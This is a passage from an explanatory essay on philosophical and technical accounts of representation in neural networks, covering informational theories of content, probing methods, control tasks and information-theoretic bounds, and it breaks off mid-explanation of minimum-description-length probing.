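# What makes an internal state of a neural network a representation

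## Two senses of "representation"

In everyday use, a representation is something that stands for something else, as a map stands for a city. Cognitive scientists adopted the term for states inside a mind or brain. For example, they explain how a rat finds food in a maze by supposing that the activity of certain brain cells stands for places in the maze, and that the rat uses this activity to navigate. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots and image classifiers, use the term in much the same way when they say that a network represents a word's grammatical number or the position of the pieces in a board game. But they also use it in a far weaker sense, and some disagreements about what networks represent arise only because people confuse the two senses.

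### How a neural network works

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit holds a number, and links run from the units of one layer to the units of the next. Each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. To get a unit's value, the network multiplies each value in the previous layer by the weight on its link to that unit, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. If h is the list of values in one layer, W the table of weights on the links out of it, b the list of constants and f the non-linear function, the next layer's values are f(Wh + b). A layer's activation is the list of values it produces for a given input. Machine-learning researchers call the layers between input and output hidden layers, and their activations hidden states.

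A neural network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. For each training example, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, replacing w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. Large language models are trained this way to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, by assigning a probability to each possible token given the preceding text. Nothing in this procedure refers to nouns, cities or truth, so if a language model comes to keep track of them, it is because doing so lowered the loss.

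A layer's activation for a given input is usually pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each of the layer's units, as Williams (2025) describes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* A transformer, the design behind most language models, produces one such point per token at every layer. Researchers often find that a property of the input, which they call a feature, lines up with a direction in this space. According to the definition in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the direction encodes the feature, and the distance along it encodes how strongly the feature is present.

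*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) finds such a direction by comparing two classes of input, such as valid and invalid arguments. The method averages the activations at a chosen layer for each class and subtracts one average from the other: v = μ₊ − μ₋. The result points from the invalid class toward the valid one, and projecting a new activation onto it gives a score for validity. The study sorts the arguments by the label the model assigns, whether or not that label is correct, to capture how the model itself divides them. Other methods find directions that nobody specified beforehand. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses one that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and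 to pictures of it, and it reaches its highest values only when the bridge is present in the input.

### Thin and strong

In one common sense of "representation", the thin sense, Claude 3 Sonnet represents the bridge, and would have done so whatever Templeton and colleagues had found. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, quote a canonical 2015 article by LeCun and colleagues that defines deep learning as "representation-learning methods with multiple levels of representation". By that definition, a network with three hidden layers has three levels of representation, even if no one has asked what they are about. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes that the word is often used as a synonym for "intermediate activation".

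Cognitive scientists use "representation" in a stronger sense than machine-learning researchers do. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation*, they posit entities inside a system that stand for other things, usually outside it, to explain how the system manages some task. So a representation in this sense has to be about something, and its being about that thing has to help explain what the system does. Harding puts the explanatory requirement as a counterfactual, that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the property. Harding calls even this notion fairly thin, because it concerns parts of a system and leaves aside what a whole person thinks.

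Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, strongly criticizes the thin sense. He starts from psychology, where many writers define cognition as the handling of representations, so a theorist whose model has none risks being told that it isn't a model of cognition. Theorists therefore stretch the word to cover whatever their models contain. Ramsey's example is the neural network, whose units and weights pass activation along; he sees no legitimate reason to describe that as representing anything. If every causal intermediary between input and output qualifies, then the claim that minds work by representation means only that something in between matters to the processing, which Ramsey calls "an utterly vacuous outlook". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the same complaint about machine learning, where the claim that a network has representations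 is likely to strike practitioners as trivial.

Landau and Keren don't object to every thin use of the word. An engineer who speaks of "the representation at layer 12" means a list of numbers and could just as well say "activation", and they think this usage is well motivated. They object when someone gathers evidence in the thin sense and draws a conclusion in the strong one. Their example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. Huh and colleagues measured how similar one model's activations are for each pair of inputs, and checked whether another model's activations show the same pattern. The patterns matched more closely in bigger and better models, even when one model handled text and the other images, and Huh and colleagues proposed that all of them are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply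 that such a comparison shows that the models organise their inputs alike, but doesn't show what any activation is about. They also cite a 2026 follow-up by Gröger and colleagues, in which many of the effects vanished after a correction for the chance correlations that larger models make possible.

### What the "waltzes" error requires

Harding argues that even if the thin sense is enough for engineers, people who study networks need the strong one, because they already rely on it whenever they explain a network's mistakes in terms of what the network took its input to be.

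Harding gives a hypothetical example involving BERT, a Google language model first trained to fill in hidden words and to tell whether one sentence follows another. Researchers attach a small classifier that reads one activation from BERT's final layer and outputs probabilities for "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". They train BERT and the classifier together on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. When they test the system on "John danced waltzes across the room", it outputs "ungrammatical". A researcher suggests that this is because the model treats "waltzes" as a verb, when it is a noun in this sentence.

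If BERT takes "waltzes" for a verb, that would be a good explanation of its wrong verdict, since a sentence with two main verbs jammed together would be ungrammatical. But in the thin sense of "representation", the activation for "waltzes" at some middle layer is a list of numbers that BERT computed from the sentence. BERT did the arithmetic correctly, every other input yields a list of numbers too, and there is nothing for this list to be mistaken about. The researcher's explanation needs a state that concerns part of speech in particular, that can indicate "verb" when the word is a noun, and that led to the wrong verdict by doing so. Without such a state, "takes 'waltzes' for a verb" only redescribes the wrong output.

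Harding adds that the suggested explanation may well be false, and that any real one would be more complicated. The argument still holds, because showing that the explanation is false also requires knowing what it would be for BERT to represent a word as a verb. Harding also allows that networks may represent no linguistic properties at all. True explanations of their behaviour would then refer to either the arithmetic on vectors or the overall mapping from inputs to outputs, with no intermediate description in terms of nouns and verbs.

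### Vehicle and content

An explanation of this kind distinguishes what philosophers call the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing. The content is what the vehicle is about, or what it represents as being the case. For a street map of Toronto, the vehicle is ink on paper and the content is a layout of streets. The vehicle can have properties that the content lacks, such as being smudged. The content can also be wrong, since a map that puts a street in the wrong place is still a map of Toronto. In BERT, the vehicle might be a direction in activation space at a certain layer, and the content might be that the word is a verb. Only the vehicle interacts with the rest of the network. Later layers multiply and add numbers, and information affects the output only through the numbers that carry it.

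The word "feature" blurs this distinction. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, gives an example from a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues. The paper describes weights as connecting features to one another, which places features inside the network, but it also says some neurons recognise "dog related features", which places features in the picture of the dog. Separating the two senses makes it easier to see that "what does this model represent?" and "which part of it does the representing?" are different questions and may call for different methods.

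Researchers disagree about which parts of a network are vehicles. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that different people pick weights, units, filters, channels or layers, and faults machine-learning researchers for being too vague about representation to offer testable hypotheses. The broadest division is between activations and weights. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes activations as temporary states of a particular computation, and weights as the more permanent store of what the network has learned. Both could be vehicles, but for different sorts of content. The activation for "waltzes" can differ between "he danced waltzes" and "she waltzes well", so it could register the word's part of speech in each sentence. The weights are the same for both sentences, so they are better placed to hold standing information, such as that Paris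 is the capital of France, which the network retains even while it processes a recipe. Harding refines the idea further by treating the whole pattern of activations over all the inputs of a task as the vehicle. That makes sense for a property like part of speech, because the activations for a single input don't show the contrast between nouns and verbs.

Representation in this sense requires neither consciousness nor belief. Yetman's main examples are the subconscious map an animal uses to navigate and the parse tree a listener's brain builds for a sentence. Hardly any listeners have beliefs about parse trees. If BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb, some component of BERT does the representing, and it doesn't follow that BERT believes anything about waltzes.

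Whether a state represents is also a separate question from what it represents. Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, argues that theorists conflate the two. A state might play the role of a representation while its content remains in dispute. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to small dark moving spots and drives the capture of prey. Neuroscientists have known this for decades, but they still disagree about whether the state represents food or small moving objects. Williams raises both questions about language models. Yetman argues that these models do represent, but stays neutral on whether their contents concern the world or only text. Ramsey has also challenged theorists to say what a state does that makes it a representation and not just a link in a causal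 chain.

### Four aspects and three levels

Baker and colleagues map the middle ground between the thin sense and the strong one by distinguishing four aspects of an internal state. First, the state may carry information about something, which means that it depends statistically on that thing (mutual information measures the dependence in bits). Second, the information may be useful for the system's goals. Wall texture is useless to a rat trying to solve a maze, but useful to a rat looking for a place to climb out. Third, the information may be in a usable format. Signals from the retina already contain the identity of the object in view, but they need several more stages of processing before a simple weighted sum of neural activity could read it off. Fourth, the system may use the information, meaning that the state causally affects what happens downstream. A state can have some of these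 aspects without the others. For example, wall texture might be easy to read off from the rat's brain and still have no effect on what the rat does.

Baker and colleagues then sort existing research into three levels. At Level 1, a representation is any state that carries information, so any non-constant function of the data counts as a representation of it. Every ordinary hidden state of a network qualifies, which makes Level 1 more or less the thin sense. A person's heart rate also qualifies, as a representation of excitement. This broad definition lets researchers ask which encodings are better, for instance which keep everything relevant to a task and discard the rest, without first arguing over whether they "really" represent. But Level 1 has no account of error. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the left for a cup on the right. The states of the visual system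 carry as much information about the cup as they did without the glasses, so at Level 1 there is no ground for saying that they misrepresent where it is. Level 1 also doesn't single out one thing that a state represents. A neuron that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of surface texture, and at Level 1 it represents all three.

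Level 2 requires the information to be useful, in a usable format, or both. The typical study trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the states, and counts its success as evidence that the property is available to the system. At Level 2, a representation can also be wrong. If a brain area responds to a face-like electrical outlet exactly as it does to a face, then at Level 1 it represents "face or outlet" and is right both times. If we assume that its task is to pick out people, its response to the outlet is a mistake. But the scientist made that assumption, and Level 2 provides no way to settle a disagreement with a colleague who describes the task differently.

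At Level 3 the system has to use the state. Evidence at this level usually comes from intervention. For example, Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, and the model described the bridge when they asked about its own physical form. Level 3 has its own weakness, because it misses states that don't do anything yet. Baker and colleagues mention a person who memorises a foreign phrase by sound alone. The memory starts to guide the person's behaviour only as they learn the language.

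They decline to rank the levels by correctness because each serves research projects that the others serve badly. They also informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference, asking at which level the visitors think about representation and at which level they publish. Some said they think at Level 3 and publish at Level 2, or think at Level 2 and publish at Level 1. Nobody reported the reverse. The sample was small and self-selected, but the answers suggest that some of these researchers mean more by "representation" than their published evidence supports.

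The levels may all be legitimate, but not all of them can explain the "waltzes" error. At Level 1, BERT's activation represents the word's part of speech, but also its spelling and its place in the sentence. At Level 2, a probe might read "verb" off the activation, which would show how the error could have come about. To claim that it did come about that way, a researcher has to alter the state and see whether the verdict changes, which is Level 3. Even a changed verdict is not quite enough, since scrambling BERT's activations at random would also alter its verdicts. Baker and colleagues point out that a stroke could disrupt a frog's prey capture without involving any content, whereas a worm hallucinated because someone stimulated the right neurons would affect the frog through its content. The strong sense requires that moving the state from "verb" to "noun" push the output toward "grammatical",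 as it would if the rest of the system treated that state as information about part of speech.

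## Carrying information about something

Nobody assigns meanings to a network's activations the way a mapmaker decides that blue ink stands for water. If a direction in BERT's activation space is about verbs, something other than a decision has to connect that direction to verbs. Philosophers call an account of this connection naturalistic if it doesn't presuppose anything that already has meaning. The simplest naturalistic account is that a state represents whatever it reliably indicates. Smoke indicates fire, and a tree's rings indicate its age, whether or not anyone notices.

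Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished this kind of indication from the meaning of words and signals. Someone who says "those spots mean measles" can't go on to say that the patient hasn't got measles. But someone who says that three rings on a bus's bell mean the bus is full can add that it isn't full and the conductor made a mistake. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural, and he explained the second in terms of what speakers intend. Thoughts are like nonnatural meaning in that they can be false. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, many philosophers since the 1970s have tried to explain how thoughts get their contents by starting from natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire.

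An invented example shows what the proposal implies for networks. After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should predict "are" rather than "is", because the verb agrees with the subject, "keys", and not with the nearest noun, "cabinet". Suppose that one unit in a middle layer, the number unit, takes either a high or a low value just before the verb. It is high for 90% of plural subjects and low for 90% of singular ones, and the two kinds of subject are equally common. Does the unit represent the subject's number?

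### Certainty or a change in probability

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed the most influential version of the proposal in a 1981 book. In his summary of the book, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) states that a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone, where k is what the receiver already knows. A gas gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. By this definition, the number unit never carries the information that the subject is plural, because a high value makes that only 90% probable.

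Dretske required more than 90% partly because he thought that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. He called this the xerox principle, and a lower threshold can break it. Suppose that the noun nearest the verb shares the subject's number in 80% of sentences, and that the number unit's errors are independent of whether it does. The unit then matches the nearest noun when both match the subject or neither does, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of sentences. With a threshold of 75%, the unit would carry information about the subject, and the subject would carry information about the nearest noun, but the unit would not carry information about the nearest noun. Dretske also wanted information to be enough for knowledge. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones, you don't know that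 it is red, so he saw no reason to say that you have the information that it is.

But real signals almost never make anything certain. Dretske replied that we always hold some background conditions fixed when we ask what information a signal carries. For example, we ignore the possibility that the spring in a voltmeter has suddenly gone soft. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), answers that many sources of error are too common to ignore, such as children who ring a doorbell and run off. The number unit goes wrong in one sentence out of ten, so whatever causes its errors is also too common to ignore.

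Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought that the demand for certainty was a mistake but that Dretske's project could survive without it. On Scarantino's version, a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes the probability of that state of affairs, relative to some background data. A high value of the number unit raises the probability of a plural subject from 50% to 90%, so the unit qualifies. This requirement is weak, since a signal that raised a probability from 1% to 2% would also meet it. It also allows a signal to carry information about something that isn't there. A monkey's eagle alarm makes an eagle more probable even when there is no eagle. Scarantino partly preserves the link between information and truth by holding that the alarm in that case carries information about an eagle, but not the information that there is an eagle.

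### Measuring information in bits

Mutual information puts a number on the probabilistic version. It comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, and its definition is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The entropy of X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about its value. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Before the number unit is read, the subject is as likely to be singular as plural, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, which leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits. The unit therefore carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the subject's number. A unit that was right half the time would carry none. For the nearest noun, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.26, so the remaining uncertainty is about 0.83 bits and the unit carries about 0.17 bits.

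These figures are averages over many sentences. For a single signal, Scarantino uses the logarithm of the ratio between the probability after the signal and the probability before it. When the number unit is right, it carries log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits about the subject's actual number. When it is wrong, it carries log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −2.32 bits, because it has lowered the probability of the true number. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these average out to 0.53. Dretske's complaint about Shannon's theory was that only amounts of information can be averaged in this way, not its content. There is no average of the news that your grandmother had a stroke and the news that your daughter is getting married. So the 0.53 bits measure how closely the unit is correlated with the subject's number, but don't determine what the unit is about in any particular sentence.

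Still, the account has several strengths. It treats information as objective, existing before anyone could interpret it; Dretske called it "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured". It also makes claims about representation testable, since researchers can record any activation and estimate how much information it carries (a probe's loss, for example, puts a lower bound on the amount). Neuroscientists rely on the same idea. In *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) describe correlating neural activity with stimuli or movements as arguably the field's dominant paradigm, with Nobel prizes for such findings from 1963 to 2014. They argue that there would be little point in calling a state a representation of something if it carried no information about it. They make correlation the first of their four criteria for representation,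 but they don't think it is enough alone.

### Why information is not enough

Carrying information isn't enough for representation, partly because mutual information is symmetric. The number unit carries 0.53 bits about the subject's number, so the subject's number carries 0.53 bits about the unit. But the plural subject of a sentence doesn't represent the state of a network that reads it. Dretske's original definition mostly avoids this problem because it requires certainty. A fingerprint on a gun may make it certain that a particular person touched it, while touching a gun doesn't make it certain that there will be a fingerprint. Requiring only a change in probability lets the number unit qualify, but it also makes the relation symmetric. A raises the probability of B exactly when B raises the probability of A, because both mean that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B).

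Information also comes in degrees. A unit that matched the subject's grammatical number in 51% of sentences would carry about 0.0003 bits about it. It would be strange to say that this unit represents grammatical number, even slightly. Dretske's requirement of certainty sets a clear threshold, but almost nothing meets it, and there is no obvious alternative. On Yetman's account, any amount of information above zero meets the information condition on representation. He expects systems with limited resources to rely mostly on states that carry much more, and he uses further conditions to rule out the rest.

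The most serious problem is that one state carries information about many things at once, as with the neuron that responds to edges. The number unit carries information about the number of the subject and of the nearest noun, but also about whether the subject ends in "s" and which verb is likely to come next. Dretske's definition already had this problem, since a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and not a circle. Dretske accepted this because he didn't think information was the same as meaning. If Herman says that he won't come to a party, his words may carry the information that he speaks English, but that isn't what they mean.

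If carrying information were enough for representation, though, a state would represent implausibly many things, because, as Yetman points out, "almost everything is correlated with everything else in some way". A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and also about the ink that the printing factory had in stock, but nobody considers it a map of the ink supply. By that standard, the number unit would represent every property of text that correlates even slightly with plural subjects, which would bring back the thin sense of representation.

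### Why training can't add information

Processing a signal, as a neural network does, can't increase the information the signal carries about its source. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. As *Neural Representations Observed* states it, if X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, meaning that X is related to Z only through Y, then I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z).

A network's layers form such a chain. The subject is singular or plural, the sentence expresses this, the first layer's activation is computed from the sentence, and the second layer's from the first. So no hidden layer can hold more information about the subject's number than the sentence does. If the sentence determines the number, it holds the full 1 bit. The number unit holds 0.53 bits, and the other 0.47 are either lost or in other units. Information can be lost, for example, when a unit replaces negative sums with zero.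 Sums of −1 and −3 both become 0, so later layers can't recover the original sum from that unit.

Training can't put information about an input into a network. It can only change the weights so that a layer preserves the information, discards it or puts it in a different format. If an untrained network with random weights gives every sentence a different activation, the activation determines the sentence and so carries all the information that the sentence does. This includes information about properties that are hard to work out, such as truth. Given the facts about the world, each sentence in a list about capital cities is either true or false, so an activation that determines the sentence also determines its truth value. In the sense that mutual information measures, the untrained network's activations therefore carry complete information about truth. But it would be absurd to say that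 a network with random weights represents the truth of "Paris is the capital of France".

Dretske also thought that a system has to discard information to recognise a pattern. A program that recognises the letter A has to respond in the same way to large and small As, and to tilted and upright ones, so it has to discard their size and slant. Similarly, a photograph of an apple carries the information that it is an apple along with its colour and surroundings, whereas the statement "that is an apple" leaves out the rest. So a layer that has learned to pick out grammatical number may well carry less information about the sentence than an untrained one.

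The inequality is more useful for reasoning from behaviour back to internal states. *Neural Representations Observed* applies it to an animal in a working-memory task, which has to respond after the stimulus has gone. If the response depends on the stimulus only through some internal state, that state must carry at least as much information about the stimulus as the response does. If a language model chooses the verb form that fits the subject in 95% of sentences, its output carries at least 0.71 bits about the subject's number. Every layer that the computation passes through must then carry at least that much, counting all its activations across the sentence. But this doesn't show which units carry the information, or whether they carry anything like "plural" rather than the words of the sentence in some scrambled form.

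### Adding further conditions

Philosophers have tried to repair the account by adding a condition on which correlations count. Dretske requires the dependence to be lawful, or nomic. His thermometer carries information about the temperature of his room but not of yours, even if both are at 72°F, because a change in your room wouldn't affect the reading. This rules out coincidences. Suppose the sentences with plural subjects in a researcher's test set happen to be longer than the others. A unit that responds only to length will match the subject's number in this test set, but changing the subject from singular to plural without changing the length wouldn't affect it. Scarantino, however, thinks that even accidental correlations carry information. If you know that every coin in a pocket is silver, you can learn that a coin is silver by learning that it came from that pocket, though you can't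 rely on the correlation for the next coin.

How much information a unit carries also depends on which sentences are counted. In a test set where the nearest noun agreed with the subject in number only half the time, the number unit would match the nearest noun in 50% of sentences and carry no information about that noun's number, even though the network was the same. Scarantino recounts that the philosopher Ruth Millikan raised this problem about bacteria that swim along the earth's magnetic field to reach water with less oxygen. Swimming north leads to less oxygen in the northern hemisphere, but not across the whole ocean. Millikan proposed counting only the cases that the organism or its species samples. For a language model, the closest equivalent would be the text it trained on.

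Another condition is that a state represents what causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. It looks equally like both, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Causation runs only one way, so this condition removes the symmetry. It could also exclude the nearest noun, since if changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" makes no difference to the number unit, the unit doesn't represent "cabinet", however well the two correlate. But a state usually has a long chain of causes. When someone sees a dog, the dog, the pattern it causes on the retina and the activity further along all cause the resulting thought. The number unit likewise depends on the subject's being plural, on the "s" at the end of "keys" and on the activations of the previous layer. The encyclopedia reports that philosophers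 have no agreed way to say which cause determines the content.

A third approach picks the candidate with the strongest statistical relation to the state, so it doesn't need a threshold. Marius Usher, in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), proposed that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* quotes a similar principle from Chris Eliasmith, on which the content of a neural response depends on the causally related set of events with the highest statistical dependence on it. This approach gives the answer one would want for the number unit, since 0.53 bits is higher than 0.17. It also allows for error, since the unit would represent a plural subject even when it is high and the subject is singular.

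If a unit represents whatever it shares the most information with, then the number unit represents the subject's number only if we exclude other things that share more. The previous layer's activations completely determine the unit's value, so they share a full bit with it, the most that a unit with two equally common values can share with anything. By the data-processing inequality, a nearer link in the chain leading to the unit never shares less information with it than a more distant one. Considering only things outside the network doesn't help, because the text also determines the unit's value. The property of having either a plural subject that the unit detects or a singular subject that it mistakes for plural would share a full bit too. If the unit represents that property, it never makes a mistake (philosophers call this the disjunction problem).

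To exclude such candidates, a theory needs a reason other than the strength of the correlation to prefer the subject's number. Dretske looked for one in learning. He held that a belief's content is the kind of information that an internal structure developed during learning to carry, even when the structure fails to carry it.

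## What a successful probe shows

Comparing the number unit's value with the subject of each sentence was enough to assess it. In a real network, information about a property may be spread across hundreds of units, so researchers train a probe to find it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, recount that three groups independently began training linear probes on the middle layers of networks in 2016. Over the next six years, researchers disagreed about what a probe's success proves, largely because they disagreed about whether the amount of information in an activation is the right thing to measure.

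### Building a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether ELMo's activations carry information about parts of speech. ELMo is a 2018 language model whose input layer gives each word a fixed vector, whatever its context. Two further layers combine information about each word with information about the words around it.

The researcher first freezes ELMo, so its weights no longer change. In the "waltzes" example, researchers trained BERT and the classifier together, which could have changed the information in BERT's activations. Next, the researcher needs labelled inputs, such as the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They run the sentences through ELMo and record each word's activation at one layer. Each activation, paired with the word's tag, is one training example. Hewitt and Liang used 39,832 sentences, containing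 about 950,000 words.

The simplest probe is linear. If h is the activation, the probe computes Ah + b, which gives one score per tag, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag. A more powerful probe has one or more hidden layers between h and the scores. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences that weren't used in training. Harding counts a probe as successful if its average loss on these sentences is below a chosen threshold. Many studies instead report accuracy, the share of words for which the probe gives the correct tag the highest probability.

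### From loss to information

The loss also gives a lower bound on mutual information, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show. Let T be the tag and R the activation. The mutual information I(T;R) is H(T) − H(T|R), but nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, because it depends on the true probability p of each tag given the activation. The probe supplies estimates q of these probabilities, and its expected loss is

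E[−log₂ q] = H(T|R) + E[KL(p‖q)].

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The loss is therefore at least H(T|R), so

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − loss.

For the number unit, H(T) is 1 bit. A probe matches the true probabilities if it gives "plural" a probability of 90% when the value is high and "singular" a probability of 90% when the value is low. Its loss is 0.47 bits, so the bound is 0.53 bits, which is all the information the unit carries. An overconfident probe that gives 99% instead is still right in 90% of sentences, but its loss is 0.68 bits, so the bound falls to 0.32. Apart from sampling error in the test set, the bound can be lower than the information in an activation but not higher, so a probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

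Pimentel and colleagues applied the bound to a multilingual version of BERT. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits, and a probe reduced it to 0.23, so BERT's activations carried at least 3.38 bits about the tag.

### Control tasks

The bound holds regardless of how the probe makes its predictions, which worried Hewitt and Liang. If an activation only identifies the word, a powerful probe can still learn to predict the tag by memorising which words are nouns. Much of the probe's accuracy would then come from what the probe itself learned.

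To measure how much a probe can do by itself, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. For every word in the vocabulary, they draw a tag at random, with roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and assign it to every occurrence of the word. "Cat" might be a preposition in every sentence. ELMo's training can't have prepared it for these pairings, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Their results for part-of-speech tagging, in per cent, include these:

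| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real task may come from its capacity. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer to 10 units, they recovered much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training and was then the most popular way to keep probes simple, didn't reliably improve selectivity. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends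 on grammatically, the probe with a large hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

A powerful probe can also make mistakes that the network didn't make. In the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer tended to label "Systems" a plural proper noun, though the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it found separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper noun, and combined them. If a probe outputs "verb" for BERT's activation for "waltzes", the mistake might likewise be the probe's rather than BERT's. But Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers who use simple probes will misread the network more often, because complex probes make fewer errors overall.

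Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task gives it one tag everywhere, so the ideal probe for the task is a lookup table. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since memory is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This was the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, which suggests that the probe itself learned much of the task, but a separate test in the same study suggested otherwise. Activations that make words easy to tell apart also contribute to accuracy on random tags, so that accuracy does not measure the probe alone.

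### Untrained networks and bare words

The last row of the table comes from a network that kept ELMo's input vectors but passed them through layers with random weights. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on its activations, against 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. By accuracy alone, training would seem to have taught ELMo's second layer almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang attribute the untrained network's result to word identity, which is easy to read from its activations and largely determines the part of speech. The higher selectivity on ELMo's second layer suggests that the probe relied less on word identity there. They also report that Zhang and Bowman found the same problem in 2018, and that the trained networks did clearly better than the untrained ones when the probes had fewer training examples.

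Probes also do well on word vectors that ignore context. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, in eleven languages. Probes extracted more information about parts of speech from BERT than from fastText in only five of them. For the grammatical relation between two words, probes extracted more information from BERT in every language, but at most 12% more.

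Subtracting the score of a baseline, such as word vectors, is an obvious remedy but can also mislead. If a layer carried part-of-speech information only for ambiguous words like "love", a probe on it would do worse than a probe on the bare words, because ambiguity is rare. Yet the layer would hold exactly the information the words lack. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) therefore train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activation together, and subtract the first score from the second. In RoBERTa, a later model of the same type as BERT, simple subtraction had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. On the new measure, the information that the input layer lacked lasted much deeper into the network, and only what the input layer already provided faded.

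### If only the amount of information mattered

Pimentel and colleagues used the bound on mutual information to argue against preferring simple probes. If a probe's purpose is to estimate mutual information, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter estimate. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activation encodes the tag or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can only learn the task from activations that carry the information.

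But the same reasoning may undermine probing in general. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never produces exactly the same activation for two different sentences, or for two positions in a sentence. This is plausible because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. Each activation then carries exactly as much information about the sentence as the text does, as an untrained network's activations can too, and researchers can know this without training a probe. A perfect probe would measure how fully a sentence determines its words' parts of speech, which is a fact about English rather than BERT.

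However, experiments in the same paper suggest that real probes don't measure how much information the activations carry. By this argument, BERT's activations can't carry less information about a word's tag than the word alone does. Yet in Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag, while the probe on fastText left only 0.23. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data: the information was in BERT's activations, but the probe couldn't learn to extract it from about 38,000 words. They urged researchers to measure ease of extraction instead of the amount of information, but left defining ease of extraction to future work.

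Hewitt and colleagues agree with the mathematics but conclude that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. Suppose someone replaced every possible sentence with a unique whole number. The numbers would carry as much information about syntax as BERT's activations do, but they would be far less useful for working out the syntax.

### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by turning probing into a problem of communication. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both had the trained probe, she could send the labels in a number of bits equal to the probe's total loss. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message has to cover its cost as well:

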